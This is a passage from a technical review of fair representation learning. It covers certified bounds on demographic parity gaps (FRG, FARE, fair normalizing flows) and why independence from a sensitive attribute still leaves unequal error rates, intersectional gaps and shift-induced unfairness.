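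Suppose an encoder trained for some other label drops the blood test and keeps one weak hint about age, which is "yes" for 60% of older people and 40% of younger people. The most accurate classifier that uses only this code follows the hint. Its accuracy is 52%, down from 90%, and its gap is 0.20. The code carries only 0.02 nats about age, but the classifier has no better information to use. This may partly explain the results on Health.

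A parity gap can also be small because the classifier gives nearly everyone the same answer. If a model gives everyone in one group a 30% chance of the outcome and everyone in the other a 45% chance, then at a threshold of 50% it predicts "no" for everyone and the gap is 0. Lowering the threshold to 40% raises the gap to 1. The original VFAE experiment on Health had this problem. The tiny gaps for trauma in the table of diagnoses might have the same cause, or trauma claims might have little to do with age.

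Pouget and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier's yes-or-no answer replaces the code the classifier was trained on. The accuracy and gap on the training label stay the same, so readers of a paper that reports only those two numbers can't tell the new code from the old one. A consumer can copy the answer, reverse it or ignore it, but none of these produces a larger gap than the original classifier had. The new code therefore stays as fair as before on every future label, but it is useless for most of them. Tests on new labels need to report both accuracy and the gap for each label, but Madras and colleagues give accuracy only as an average over their ten diagnoses.

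### How many tasks have researchers tried?

The next table counts the new labels for which these experiments and the early one by Zemel and colleagues measured unfairness between groups of people or neighbourhoods.

| Experiment | New labels | Dataset | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zemel and colleagues | Age | Adult | Sex |
| Song and colleagues | Income; credit risk | Adult; German credit | Sex; age |
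| Madras and colleagues | Ten diagnoses | Health | Age |
| Creager and colleagues | Violent crime; heavy makeup | Neighbourhoods; CelebA | Three for each dataset |
| Pouget and colleagues | Four on income and work; four diagnoses | ACS; Health | Sex; age |

The four diagnoses that Pouget and colleagues used are all among the ten that Madras and colleagues used, so the tests cover 19 distinct labels from six datasets. More than half of these labels are diagnoses from a single dataset. Two others, earnings and income above $30,000, match the training label so often that they are hardly new tasks. None of the tests used an individual's race as the sensitive attribute; the closest attribute was the share of a neighbourhood's residents who are Black.

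A single label can show that a method fails, but passing a few tests doesn't show that it is safe. No method in the table was tested on more than ten new labels. If a method passed ten independent tests on randomly chosen labels, its failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The real tests are weaker evidence, because the ten diagnoses come from the same patients and the same encoder, and Madras and colleagues chose them because they were the most common.

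The tests also rarely combine a new label with a strong classifier. Madras and colleagues, Creager and colleagues, and Pouget and colleagues all used small neural networks, and Song and colleagues used logistic regression. Locatello and colleagues used boosted trees, but on pictures of objects. For data about people, the closest test is by Gupta and colleagues, who ran Song and colleagues' method and used a random forest to predict labels that the encoder had never seen, though these were the standard labels for the Adult and Health datasets.

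## Do the limits hold for people outside the training data?

Consumers apply their models to people the producer has never seen. The theorems about mutual information and total variation concern the whole population, but the producer has only a sample of it, and training favours encoders with a low penalty on that sample. The penalty is therefore usually lower on the training data than over the whole population.

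Suppose a producer trains 20 encoders, each with a true parity gap of 0.10, and estimates each gap from a fresh sample of 1,250 people per group. With approval rates near one half, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.063, so a producer who chooses that encoder and publishes its estimate will understate the gap by more than a third on average. With 1,000 encoders, the lowest estimate averages about 0.035. Gradient descent can introduce the same kind of bias when it adjusts thousands of weights to reduce a penalty on the training records.

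Measuring the chosen encoder again on people whose data wasn't used to choose it removes this bias and leaves ordinary sampling error. A certificate accounts for that error as well. It gives an upper bound on the parity gap of every downstream model, and the bound holds for new data with a stated probability, such as 95%. The bound applies to approval rates in the population, so the gap in a small batch can exceed it. A lender with 50 applicants per group could see a gap of 0.1 by chance alone.

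### An encoder that has to pass a test

Luo and colleagues build a held-out test into the training procedure. In their 2025 framework, FRG, the producer chooses a limit $\varepsilon$ on the parity gap and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. The aim is

$$P\big(\text{worst parity gap} \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where the worst gap covers all consumers and all tasks, and the probability is over the random draw of the training data. FRG works as follows:

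1. The producer sets aside 10% of the training data for the final test.
2. On the other 90%, the producer trains a VAE whose encoder and decoder both receive $s$. Training maximises the usual VAE objective while keeping an estimated upper bound on an adversary's parity gap below $\varepsilon$. The adversary takes between 1 and 10 training steps each time the encoder changes, and a learned weight enforces the limit.
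3. The producer freezes the encoder and trains a separate adversary to predict $S$ from the codes, still using the 90%.
4. The producer runs this adversary on the 10%, pairing people from one group with people from the other. The difference between the adversary's outputs for the two members of a pair, averaged over $m$ pairs, estimates the gap. Student's t-distribution gives the interval $\bar d \pm t\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The end of the interval farther from zero is the upper bound.
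5. If the bound is at most $\varepsilon$, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

If an encoder fails the test, the producer can't train another one and test it on the same people. Repeating this until an encoder passed would bring back the bias the test is meant to remove.

The search in step 2 uses the same records thousands of times, so its own estimate of the bound is too low. Luo and colleagues compensate by multiplying that estimate by a factor $\alpha$, normally 2. They tried different factors on Adult with a strict target, a gap of at most 0.035 with 99% confidence:

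| Factor $\alpha$ | Runs that returned an encoder | AUC for predicting income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0% | – |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.59 |
| 2.25 and above | 100% | 0.50 |

With a small factor, the encoders looked fair during training but failed the test every time. They always passed with a large factor, but their AUC was then 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The useful settings in between reached an AUC of only 0.59.

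### Twenty training sets

Luo and colleagues tested whether methods that seem to meet the limit during tuning still meet it on new people. They trained FRG and six earlier methods on 20 randomly drawn training sets each, then counted how often the parity gap on separate test data exceeded the limit. They allowed a failure rate of 10%. On Adult and Heritage Health, the sensitive attribute was gender, and the limits ran from 0.04 to 0.16. On Income, the Californian census data, it was marital status with five categories, and the limits ran from 0.16 to 0.48.

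For each earlier method, they looked for settings that kept the gap within the limit on validation data for the main task (income, or the Charlson Index on Health). They then tested the same codes on other tasks, such as predicting whether a patient in Health was over 50. The hardest task on every dataset was predicting $S$ itself, which is what a consumer who wanted to discriminate would do.

| Method | Main task | Age, on Health | Predicting $S$ |
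|---|---|---|---|
| Moyer and colleagues | Held on Adult and Health | Failed more often | Failed more often |
| Song and colleagues | Often failed | Failed more often still | Failed more often still |
| Madras and colleagues | Often failed | Failed more often still | Failed more often still; consistently on Health |
| Gupta and colleagues | Often failed | No increase reported | Failed more often; consistently on Health |
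| FARE | Held | Held | Held |
| FRG | Held | Held | Held |

Failures were more common at stricter limits. Of the four mutual-information and adversarial methods, only Moyer and colleagues' kept to the limits on a main task, and its codes led to more failures when the task changed. Among the methods that kept to the limits, FRG usually gave the highest AUC, especially at strict limits. It returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs.

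Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, but only the main-task column measures the effect of new people alone. The other two columns also change the task, which can widen the gap even among people in the training set.

On the main task, ordinary variation between runs could also explain some failures. When several settings met the limit, Luo and colleagues chose the one with the highest AUC, which tends to favour settings close to the limit. If a method's gap averages 0.038 with a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs, it will exceed 0.04 in 42% of runs even without overfitting. Whether the cause was overfitting or ordinary variation, the producer who relied on the validation result would have been wrong.

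Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a failure rate below 10%. A method with no failures in 20 independent runs could have a true failure rate as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and these runs weren't fully independent because the training sets came from the same pool of people.

### Why the mutual-information test gave way to an adversary

The 2023 version of FRG did not use an adversary. Luo and colleagues used the theorem of Gupta and colleagues to convert the limit on the gap into a limit on $I(Z;S)$, then tested whether $C_1$, the VAE's divergence from the prior, was below that limit. If a representation passes, the gap stays within its limit for every downstream model that uses the representation.

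To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 on Adult, the theorem requires $C_1$ to be at most 0.0044 nats, although its sharper form guarantees a gap of 0.1 at that level. But a code that meets this limit on $C_1$ contains at most 0.0044 nats of information about a person's entire record. Luo and colleagues trained 60 encoders on different amounts of data, with a target confidence of 90%. Every run returned a solution and the failure rate stayed below 10%, but the measured gaps were close to zero and the AUC for income was low. A VAE with no fairness penalty exceeded a gap of 0.2 in more than 10% of runs when it had less than 65% of the training data.

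They then relaxed the test by adding two slack terms, $\gamma$ and $\upsilon$:

$$C_1 \le \psi(\varepsilon) + \gamma + \upsilon$$

Here $\psi(\varepsilon)$ is the limit from the theorem, $\gamma$ allows for the looseness of the theorem, and $\upsilon$ allows for the difference between $C_1$ and $I(Z;S)$. The guarantee would survive if neither $\gamma$ nor $\upsilon$ exceeded the looseness it stands for, but nobody knows how large that looseness is. For a gap of 0.08 on Adult, Luo and colleagues estimated a total limit of 0.32 nats, about 450 times the theorem's own limit. With a limit that large, even the sharper form of the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.85. They acknowledge that the adjusted method loses its formal guarantee.

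In practice, the adjusted method kept the failure rate within 10% on Adult and on UTK-Face, a set of photographs with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. On Adult, it had the highest AUC of the methods that kept to the limit. The plain VAE and the method of Song and colleagues sometimes had a higher AUC but exceeded 0.08 more often. The VFAE and the method of Moyer and colleagues lost accuracy when tuned to stay below that value.

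The 2025 version could have used a different upper bound on $I(Z;S)$, but Luo and colleagues found problems with the alternatives. For example, the contrastive estimate of Gupta and colleagues should, if anything, underestimate $I(Z;X \mid S)$, but it tended to overestimate it when computed by reusing records from the same dataset. The resulting bound on $I(Z;S)$ could therefore be too low.

### What the adversary has to get right

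Luo and colleagues gained accuracy by switching to an adversary, but they lost a guarantee that held whatever the consumer did. The new guarantee holds only if the people in the data are independent draws from one population, there are enough of them for the t-distribution to apply, and the adversary is optimal. A weak adversary makes the bound too low, so a failed attack is no more conclusive than a failed probe. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because no one can certify real-valued codes from a sample alone.

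Luo and colleagues prove a formula that shows what an optimal adversary should maximise:

$$\text{parity gap} = \frac{|\text{Cov}(\hat Y, S)|}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

In practice they train the adversary to predict $S$ by standard methods and report that this is sufficient. But when the groups differ in size, the most accurate predictor of $S$ may not have the largest gap. In the earlier example, no probe could be more accurate than always guessing the majority group, $S=0$. An adversary that does this has a gap of 0, while the worst consumer's gap is 0.5. An adversary that gave both groups equal weight would detect the leaked information about $S$.

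This could matter for Adult. The test set contains about 2,500 people, about 820 of them from the smaller group, which allows about 820 independent pairs. If the adversary answered "yes" for about half of each group, sampling error alone would add 0.041 to the bound, and no encoder could pass at a limit of 0.04. Nearly all runs passed, so either the adversary's outputs varied much less than that, as they do when it gives almost everyone the same answer, or some pairs shared people and weren't independent.

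A producer could drop the assumption about the t-distribution by using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity. Luo and colleagues tried it and found it too conservative. With 820 pairs, it would add 0.085 to the bound, making the limits of 0.04 and 0.08 impossible to meet.

### Certifying by counting

FARE avoids the adversary by using the leaves of a decision tree as its only codes. The tree sorts people by questions such as whether they are over 24 or have a degree. Because there are only $k$ possible codes, the producer can work out the best attack by counting how many people from each group are in each leaf.

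To build the tree, FARE chooses the questions that minimise

$$(1-\gamma)\,2p_y(1-p_y) + \gamma\big(0.5 - 2p_s(1-p_s)\big)$$

averaged over the resulting cells, where $p_y$ and $p_s$ are the shares of people in a cell with $Y=1$ and $S=1$. The first part is small when people in a cell have the same label, and the second when the two groups are evenly mixed. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on fairness.

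Write $\Delta$ for the worst gap. For a finite set of cells,

$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{cell } i)\,\max\left(\frac{P(S=0 \mid \text{cell } i)}{2P(S=0)},\; \frac{P(S=1 \mid \text{cell } i)}{2P(S=1)}\right)$$

The certificate replaces each unknown probability with a value that errs on the safe side. Suppose a producer has 10,000 training people, half from each group, and a tree with three cells. The counts below come from 3,000 people whom the producer did not use to build the tree:

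| Cell | $S=0$ | $S=1$ | Larger group's share | Upper limit on that share | Cell's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 50% | 54.0% | 0.555 |
| B | 550 | 450 | 55% | 58.9% | 0.606 |
| C | 450 | 550 | 55% | 58.9% | 0.606 |

The plain estimate of the worst gap is $100/1500 = 0.067$. The 95% certificate takes three steps, which share the 5% chance of error:

1. **Group sizes (0.5%).** From the training data, each group makes up at least 48.6% of the population. Dividing by twice this share multiplies the limits in the next step by 1.029.
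2. **Cells (4%).** An exact binomial interval gives the upper limits in the table. All three must hold at once, so each gets a third of the 4%. Multiplying by 1.029 gives the last column.
3. **Cell frequencies (0.5%).** A further 3,000 people show how common each cell is. If they are spread evenly, the average of the last column is 0.589, and Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.0015 for sampling error.

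The total is 0.591, so the certificate is $2(0.591) - 1 = 0.18$, nearly three times the estimate. With ten times as many people in every sample, the certificate would fall to 0.10. If the producer instead divided each of the three cells into ten with the same proportions, the plain estimate would still be 0.067. But each cell would contain 100 people, and the certificate would rise to about 0.42.

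*FARE* reports the same trade-off in its experiments, where the measured gap is that of a consumer who trains a small neural network:

| Emphasis of the settings | Most cells allowed | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
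| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The last two columns differ partly because of sampling error and partly because an ordinary consumer has a smaller gap than the worst possible one. On Health, one set of codes had a certificate of 0.391 and a measured gap of 0.262. Twenty-four other classifiers, half of them trained to be as unfair as possible, all had gaps below the certificate, though several had larger gaps than the original consumer.

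The 95% confidence applies to one tree that the producer fixed before counting. If the producer certifies 50 trees with the same people and releases the one with the lowest certificate, the choice again depends on an estimate, so the 95% no longer holds. Certifying each tree at 99.9% confidence would restore 95% overall, but the certificate would be looser.

### Encoders with known densities

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) keeps real-valued codes and makes the best attack computable in another way. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can be run backwards and whose structure makes it easy to calculate how it stretches or squeezes a distribution. The method trains one flow for each group, so that the two groups' codes have nearly the same distribution. With a single feature, such as income, the two encoders could replace each person's income with their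 percentile within their own group. This loses no information within a group, and the percentile doesn't reveal which group the person belongs to. The producer needs to know $S$ for every new person to choose the right encoder.

If the producer knows the density $p_s(x)$ of records in each group, the density of codes follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$p_s(z) = p_s\big(f_s^{-1}(z)\big)\left|\det \frac{\partial f_s^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

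The best attack guesses whichever group gives the code the higher density. To measure its gap, the producer draws samples from the known densities and counts the attack's guesses. About 3,500 samples per group are enough to bound the worst gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 87,000 are enough for 0.01. The samples come from a formula, so drawing them takes computing time but doesn't require real people.

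Nobody knows the true density of census or medical records, so Balunović and colleagues estimate it. They prove that if each estimate is within total variation distance $\eta$ of the truth, the true worst gap is at most the calculated gap plus $2\eta$. An error of 0.05 in each density would add 0.1 to this bound. They acknowledge that computing the error is often intractable and suggest that regulators could set rules for estimating densities. *FARE* objects that estimating a density with high confidence requires restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the density can change.

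On a version of the Adult dataset simplified into categories, with uninformative columns dropped, the calculated bound limited an adversary to 61.1% accuracy in telling two equally common groups apart, which means a gap of at most 0.22. An actual adversary reached 59.6% on real test data, which means a gap of at least 0.19, so the density estimate seems to have been good enough in this case. Income predictions were 84.4% accurate, compared with about 86% for three adversarial methods whose codes stronger adversaries could attack successfully.

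### What a certificate costs

The figures in the next table come from different datasets and experiments, so they show rough sizes and not a ranking.

| Method | Bound on the worst gap for new people | What the bound assumes, besides independent samples | Usefulness of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | None | – | AUC among the highest |
| VFAE; Moyer and colleagues | None computed | – | Lower AUC when tuned to a gap of 0.08 |
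| FRG 2023, strict test | 0.2 | Enough people for the t-distribution | Low AUC |
| FRG 2023, with slack | 0.85 (target 0.08) | Enough people for the t-distribution | Comparable to VAEs with penalties |
| FRG 2025 | 0.04 to 0.16 on Adult | An optimal adversary; enough people for the t-distribution | Highest AUC of the methods that held, in most cases |
| FARE | 0.03 to 0.30 | Nothing further | At best within 1.5 points of the accuracy on raw data |
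| Fair normalizing flows | 0.22 on Adult | Known densities | Accuracy about 1.5 points below adversarial methods |

Luo and colleagues criticise FARE because its certificates are often several times larger than the gap the producer wants, and because tuning it for different limits often gives the same certificate. Both criticisms are fair, and FRG is much easier to use for a producer who wants a particular limit. But FRG's bounds are tighter partly because they allow for the sampling error of only one adversary, whereas FARE's cover every possible rule on its cells. A better adversary can therefore invalidate FRG's bound without affecting FARE's.

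FARE loses accuracy on new tasks when its certificate is lowered. In tests on Health diagnoses that it hadn't trained on, the codes that predicted metabolic conditions with 74.0% accuracy had a certificate of 0.48. Lowering the certificate to 0.12 reduced accuracy to 66.1%. For miscellaneous heart conditions, FARE's most accurate codes with a measured gap of at most 0.05 had a certificate of 0.57, so the small measured gap was weak evidence of how large a gap another consumer could produce from the same codes.

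## Which kinds of unfairness remain when dependence is zero?

Suppose a producer releases a code $Z$ with $I(Z;S) = 0$ exactly, for the whole population. Every consumer who uses $Z$ alone then has a parity gap of zero. But a lender who uses it can approve two groups at the same rate and still choose the wrong people in one of them.

### Equal approval rates, unequal mistakes

Let $Z$ be a fair coin flip, independent of $S$. In the group $S=0$, which makes up 80% of people, the label $Y$ equals $Z$. In the group $S=1$, the label is the opposite of $Z$. A consumer who sees only $Z$ does best by approving everyone with $Z=1$, and this rule is right for 80% of people:

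| | Share of people | Approval rate | Approval rate if $Y=1$ | Approval rate if $Y=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S=0$ | 80% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| $S=1$ | 20% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Parity holds exactly, but the rule selects every deserving person in one group and none in the other. The two groups have the same base rate (the share of people with $Y=1$), so a perfect predictor would satisfy both parity and equalised odds.

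A milder version could easily happen in practice. Suppose that in each group, half the people would repay a loan and half have a high credit score, so the score is independent of group. In one group the score is right about repayment for 90% of people. In the other, whose members have short credit histories, it is right for only 50%. A lender who approves everyone with a high score then approves 90% of the people who would repay in the first group and 50% in the second.

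*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) calls it a common misunderstanding that a code without sensitive information makes predictions fair by every definition. Such a code is independent of the group in the population as a whole, but it can still depend on the group among people with the same label. In the coin example, $I(Z;S)$ is zero while $I(Z;S \mid Y)$ is 0.500 nats, which is all the information there is about $S$.

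The objective of a VFAE trained without labels allows a code whose meaning is reversed between groups. Suppose half of each group owns a home, and homeowners are the people who repay. The encoder could use $Z=1$ for homeowners in one group and for tenants in the other. The decoder receives $s$, so it can still recover home ownership perfectly. The two groups' codes have the same distribution, so the MMD penalty is zero. Using $Z=1$ for all homeowners gets the same score. Smooth networks may well favour this consistent code, but the objective doesn't require it.

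Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no code that varies within each group can guarantee equalised odds for every label a consumer might predict. They assume that each record determines a person's group and label, and that the consumer sees only the code, both in training and in use. For any rule that approves some people and rejects others in both groups, there is a label that agrees with the rule in one group and disagrees with it in the other, as in the coin example. The rule then approves all the deserving people in the first group and none in the second.

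### Protecting a known label

A producer who knows the label can instead penalise $I(Z;S \mid Y)$, which protects equalised odds for that label in the same way as the conditional penalty in *Deep Fair Learning*. *MIFair* applies the same idea to a model's predictions. For equal opportunity, it penalises the mutual information between $\hat Y$ and $S$ among people with $Y=1$, and for equalised odds it adds a similar term for people with $Y=0$.

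Protecting several labels at once is harder. Lechner and colleagues consider two different labels on the same population, at least one of which has different base rates in the two groups. They prove that no code can meet all three of these conditions:

1. Every rule that uses the code satisfies equalised odds for the first label.
2. Every rule that uses the code satisfies equalised odds for the second label.
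3. The code allows perfect prediction of both labels.

Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of a second would repay a loan, 40% of each group will make an insurance claim, and claims and repayment are independent within each group. If a code allows perfect prediction of both, an insurer could use it to predict repayment and insure only the people who would repay. Among people who will make no claim, the insurer would accept 50% of the first group and 30% of the second.

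The theorem as stated fails in one case, when the two labels are exact opposites, such as repaying and defaulting, because a code that records only repayment then meets all three conditions. The theorem also depends on a consumer who ignores the label it is supposed to predict. An insurer who predicted claims perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, so the result is more relevant to hostile consumers than to ordinary ones.

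### Does an accurate code help?

Shen and colleagues have a partial positive result for producers who don't know the label. They describe a code with two numbers:

$$\alpha = TV\big(P(z \mid S=0), P(z \mid S=1)\big), \qquad \beta = 1 - TV\big(P(z \mid Y=0), P(z \mid Y=1)\big)$$

The first is the worst parity gap. The second is zero when the code determines the label and one when it carries no information about the label. If both are zero, then parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all hold, along with three measures of calibration (whether a given prediction means the same thing in each group). Both can be zero only if the groups have equal base rates. Otherwise, every one of these gaps is at most

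$$C \max(\alpha, \beta)$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the base rates and group sizes. Shen and colleagues find the exact limits by solving linear programs.

They argue that the tasks without a useful guarantee matter less, because a code with a large $\beta$ gives inaccurate predictions that nobody is likely to deploy. This is reasonable for large groups but not for small ones. If the group with reversed labels in the coin example makes up 5% of people, the best rule is 95% accurate and $\beta$ is only 0.1, but the rule still misses every deserving person in that group. The constant $C$ must therefore be at least 10 for this group, and at least 50 for a group that makes up 1% of people.

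Shen and colleagues trained a code to reconstruct the Adult records, with an MMD penalty and no income labels. The difference in true-positive rates was 0.038, down from 0.096 without the penalty. The theoretical limit on this difference was 1, so it guaranteed nothing. The limits were more useful on images of simple objects whose attributes were independent. With the object's colour as $S$ and the background colour as the label, the measured difference was 0.004 and the limit was 0.106. Even these limits are estimates, because Shen and colleagues calculated $\alpha$ with a probe, which can only give a lower bound.

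Another way to compare mistakes is by the share of approved people in each group who were deserving. In the coin example, this share is 100% in one group and 0% in the other. Lechner and colleagues show that no code can equalise this share for every consumer when base rates differ, because a consumer can always approve everyone, which makes each group's share equal to its base rate.

### What parity costs in accuracy

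When base rates differ, parity also forces some wrong decisions. Write $\text{Err}_0$ and $\text{Err}_1$ for the error rates in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon prove that any predictor that satisfies parity has

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge \big|P(Y=1 \mid S=0) - P(Y=1 \mid S=1)\big|$$

Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of the other would repay, and a lender approves the same share $q$ of each. In either group, the share of people the lender approves can differ from the share who would repay only if the lender makes mistakes, so the error rate is at least that difference. The two error rates therefore add up to at least $|q - 0.3| + |q - 0.1|$, which is never below 0.2. Even a lender who knows exactly who would repay can't do better than this:

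| Approval rate in both groups | Lowest error, group with 30% base rate | Lowest error, group with 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% |

At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. If the groups differ in size, a lender minimises overall error by setting $q$ to the base rate of the larger group, which puts all the unavoidable errors in the smaller one. If the smaller group has the 30% base rate, the lender rejects two thirds of that group's good borrowers. If the smaller group has the 10% base rate, two thirds of its approved borrowers will default.

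Zhao and Gordon show that allowing a small parity gap reduces the lower bound on the summed errors by the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.05 would reduce it from 0.2 to 0.15 here.

They also trained a network to predict income on Adult, with an adversary that tried to predict sex from its last hidden layer. As they increased the adversary's weight, the results were:

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference between the error rates |
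|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

The two groups' base rates differ by 0.197, so at exact parity their error rates must sum to at least 0.197. But income is hard to predict, and the error rates already summed to 0.275 without the adversary. Reducing the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032 therefore added only 0.020 to the sum. Increasing the adversary's weight from 5 to 50 added another 0.065 and reduced the gap by only 0.004 more.

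The last column is a test of a more hopeful result from Zhao and Gordon. They prove that the groups' error rates can't differ by more than the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and how often the best rules for the two groups disagree. The second is zero for a code independent of $S$, but the third can still be large. In the coin example, the best rules disagree about everyone. On Adult, the difference in error rates hardly changed.

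Equalised odds involves a different trade-off, because a perfect predictor satisfies it whatever the base rates are. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures a predictor's usefulness by $I(\hat Y;Y)$ and its violation of equalised odds by $I(\hat Y;S \mid Y)$, then examines how useful a predictor can be at each level of violation. If a lender can choose between two models at random and record which one it used, the best achievable usefulness is a concave function of the violation, so each further reduction of the same size in violation lowers that usefulness by at least as much as the one before.

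Suppose the features $X$ are independent of $S$ among people with the same label, and every combination of label and group occurs. Xu shows that, in this case, no predictor that satisfies equalised odds is more useful than the best predictor that ignores $S$. For example, a lender who knows that one group repays more often could improve its predictions by approving borderline applicants from that group only, but this would make the groups' error rates unequal.

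In Xu's experiments on a bank's marketing data, the loss of usefulness was small until the violation was close to zero, and then it rose steeply. A lender who tolerates a tiny violation could keep nearly all of the usefulness. The pattern was similar for parity on Adult, where the last small reduction in the gap caused by far the largest loss.

### When the consumer has other data

The guarantee assumes that the consumer has nothing but $Z$. Let $S$ and $W$ be independent fair coin flips, and let $Z$ be $S$ XOR $W$, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match:

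| $S$ | $W$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so neither $Z$ nor $W$ alone reveals anything about $S$, but a consumer who has both can produce a parity gap of 1. The general formula is

$$I(Z,W;S) = I(W;S) + I(Z;S \mid W)$$

and the producer controls only the last term. To make it zero, the producer has to know what $W$ is.

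Ordinary data can have the same effect. In the earlier example, normalizing flows replace each person's income with their percentile among people of the same sex. If the median income is $40,000 for men and $30,000 for women, a person at the 50th percentile with an income of $30,000 must be a woman. Most lenders ask for income on the application form, so they could work out the sex of nearly every applicant.

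Lechner and colleagues give an example in which every rule that uses only one of two features satisfies equalised odds, but a rule that uses both violates it as badly as possible. They also show that the same feature can make an honest consumer's rule more or less fair, depending on the other columns. In their example, the population has 12 people and the added feature is unrelated to both group and label. Adding it to one set of columns raises the most accurate rule's equalised-odds gap (the average of the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates) from 0 to 1/3. Adding it to another set lowers the gap from 1/6 to 0. A producer therefore can't judge a feature's fairness without knowing which other features the consumer will combine it with.

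The producer can require consumers, by contract, to use $Z$ alone. This would restore the parity guarantee if consumers complied, but it wouldn't prevent unequal error rates, which occur in the coin example even though the consumer sees only $Z$. The requirement would also be hard to enforce. A lender needs an applicant's name, address and income to issue a loan, so the producer would have to check that none of these reached the model.

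### Combinations of attributes

A code can be independent of sex and independent of race but still reveal the combination. Suppose four groups of equal size apply for jobs, and an employer makes offers at these rates:

| | Race A | Race B | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The parity gap is zero for sex and for race, but it is 0.6 between women of race A and women of race B. The decisions carry no information about either attribute alone, but they carry 0.193 nats about the pair. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) give a similar hiring example in *INFOFAIR*.

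They treat the attributes as a single attribute with one value for each combination. Independence from this combined attribute implies independence from every subset of the attributes, so a producer or lender doesn't need to train a new model for each subset. Independence from each attribute separately doesn't guarantee independence from the combination, as the table shows.

Kang and colleagues penalise the mutual information between a model's predictions and the combined attribute. They start from the adversary's lower bound on this quantity, which Song and colleagues call $C_2$, and add an estimate of the gap between the bound and the true value. Ordinary adversarial training ignores this gap. The penalty would equal the mutual information if the estimate were exact.

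*MIFair* uses the combined attribute too, but estimates the penalty by counting. Its experiments on Adult combine race, sex and relationship status into eight groups. Counting works only if every group appears in each training batch, which is difficult for small groups. In the CelebA photographs that *MIFair* uses, women without the "chubby" label outnumber women with it by hundreds to one. A group that makes up 0.2% of the data would be missing from about 60% of batches of 256 people.

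Both methods penalise the predictions of one model. A producer could apply the same idea to a released code, as Song and colleagues did when they combined age and sex on Health. But each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so ten attributes would make 1,024 groups, with an average of 144 people per group in the Health data. The producer can also only include attributes that were recorded. A code that is independent of sex and race may still depend on disability if nobody asked about it.

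### New populations

If $I(Z;S)=0$, a new label can't create a parity gap in the same population, but a change of population can. Pouget and colleagues found large gaps on new labels, but they used codes that still carried information about the attribute.

Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a country have $Z=1$, and a bank approves applicants with $Z=1$. One branch advertises in places that happen to attract mostly men with $Z=1$ and women with $Z=0$. If 70% of its male applicants and 40% of its female applicants have $Z=1$, the branch's parity gap is 0.3.

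Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful code guarantees parity on every population. Any rule that doesn't treat everyone alike has a parity gap of 1 on some population. In their proof, that population contains only people from one group whom the rule approves and people from the other group whom it rejects.

Real populations rarely change so much, and some changes do no harm. A change in the ratio between the groups has no effect on parity by itself, although Lechner and colleagues treat it as a problem. In their example, the training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 and 37 applicants. If the applicants from each group are typical of that group, the bank still approves both groups at the same rate, apart from chance. Changes within the groups can affect parity, but if each group's distribution of codes moves by a total variation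 distance of at most $\eta$, the parity gap can't exceed $2\eta$. A producer could use this bound to state how different a consumer's applicants may be, though someone would still have to measure the difference.

### Biased records

Many researchers want a fair model to work well for every group, and don't regard equal approval rates as a goal in themselves. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ask whether removing sensitive information serves this aim. They divide the features of a medical image into those that the disease causes, such as a lesion, and those that the sensitive attribute causes, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the second kind of feature doesn't help to predict the label once we know the first.

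They describe three ways in which a dataset can be biased:

- **Presentation.** The disease looks different in the two groups, for example because doctors diagnose one group later.
- **Prevalence.** The disease is more common in one group's records.
- **Annotation.** Doctors label the same condition differently in the two groups.

Jones and colleagues call the removal of sensitive information effective if an ordinary model would have encoded that information. They call it harmless if the code keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label in the test data. They argue that removal can't be both when the training and test data come from the same distribution. Encoding the sensitive features helps an ordinary model only if the training data are biased. If the test data have the same bias, those features also help to predict the test labels, so removing them lowers accuracy.

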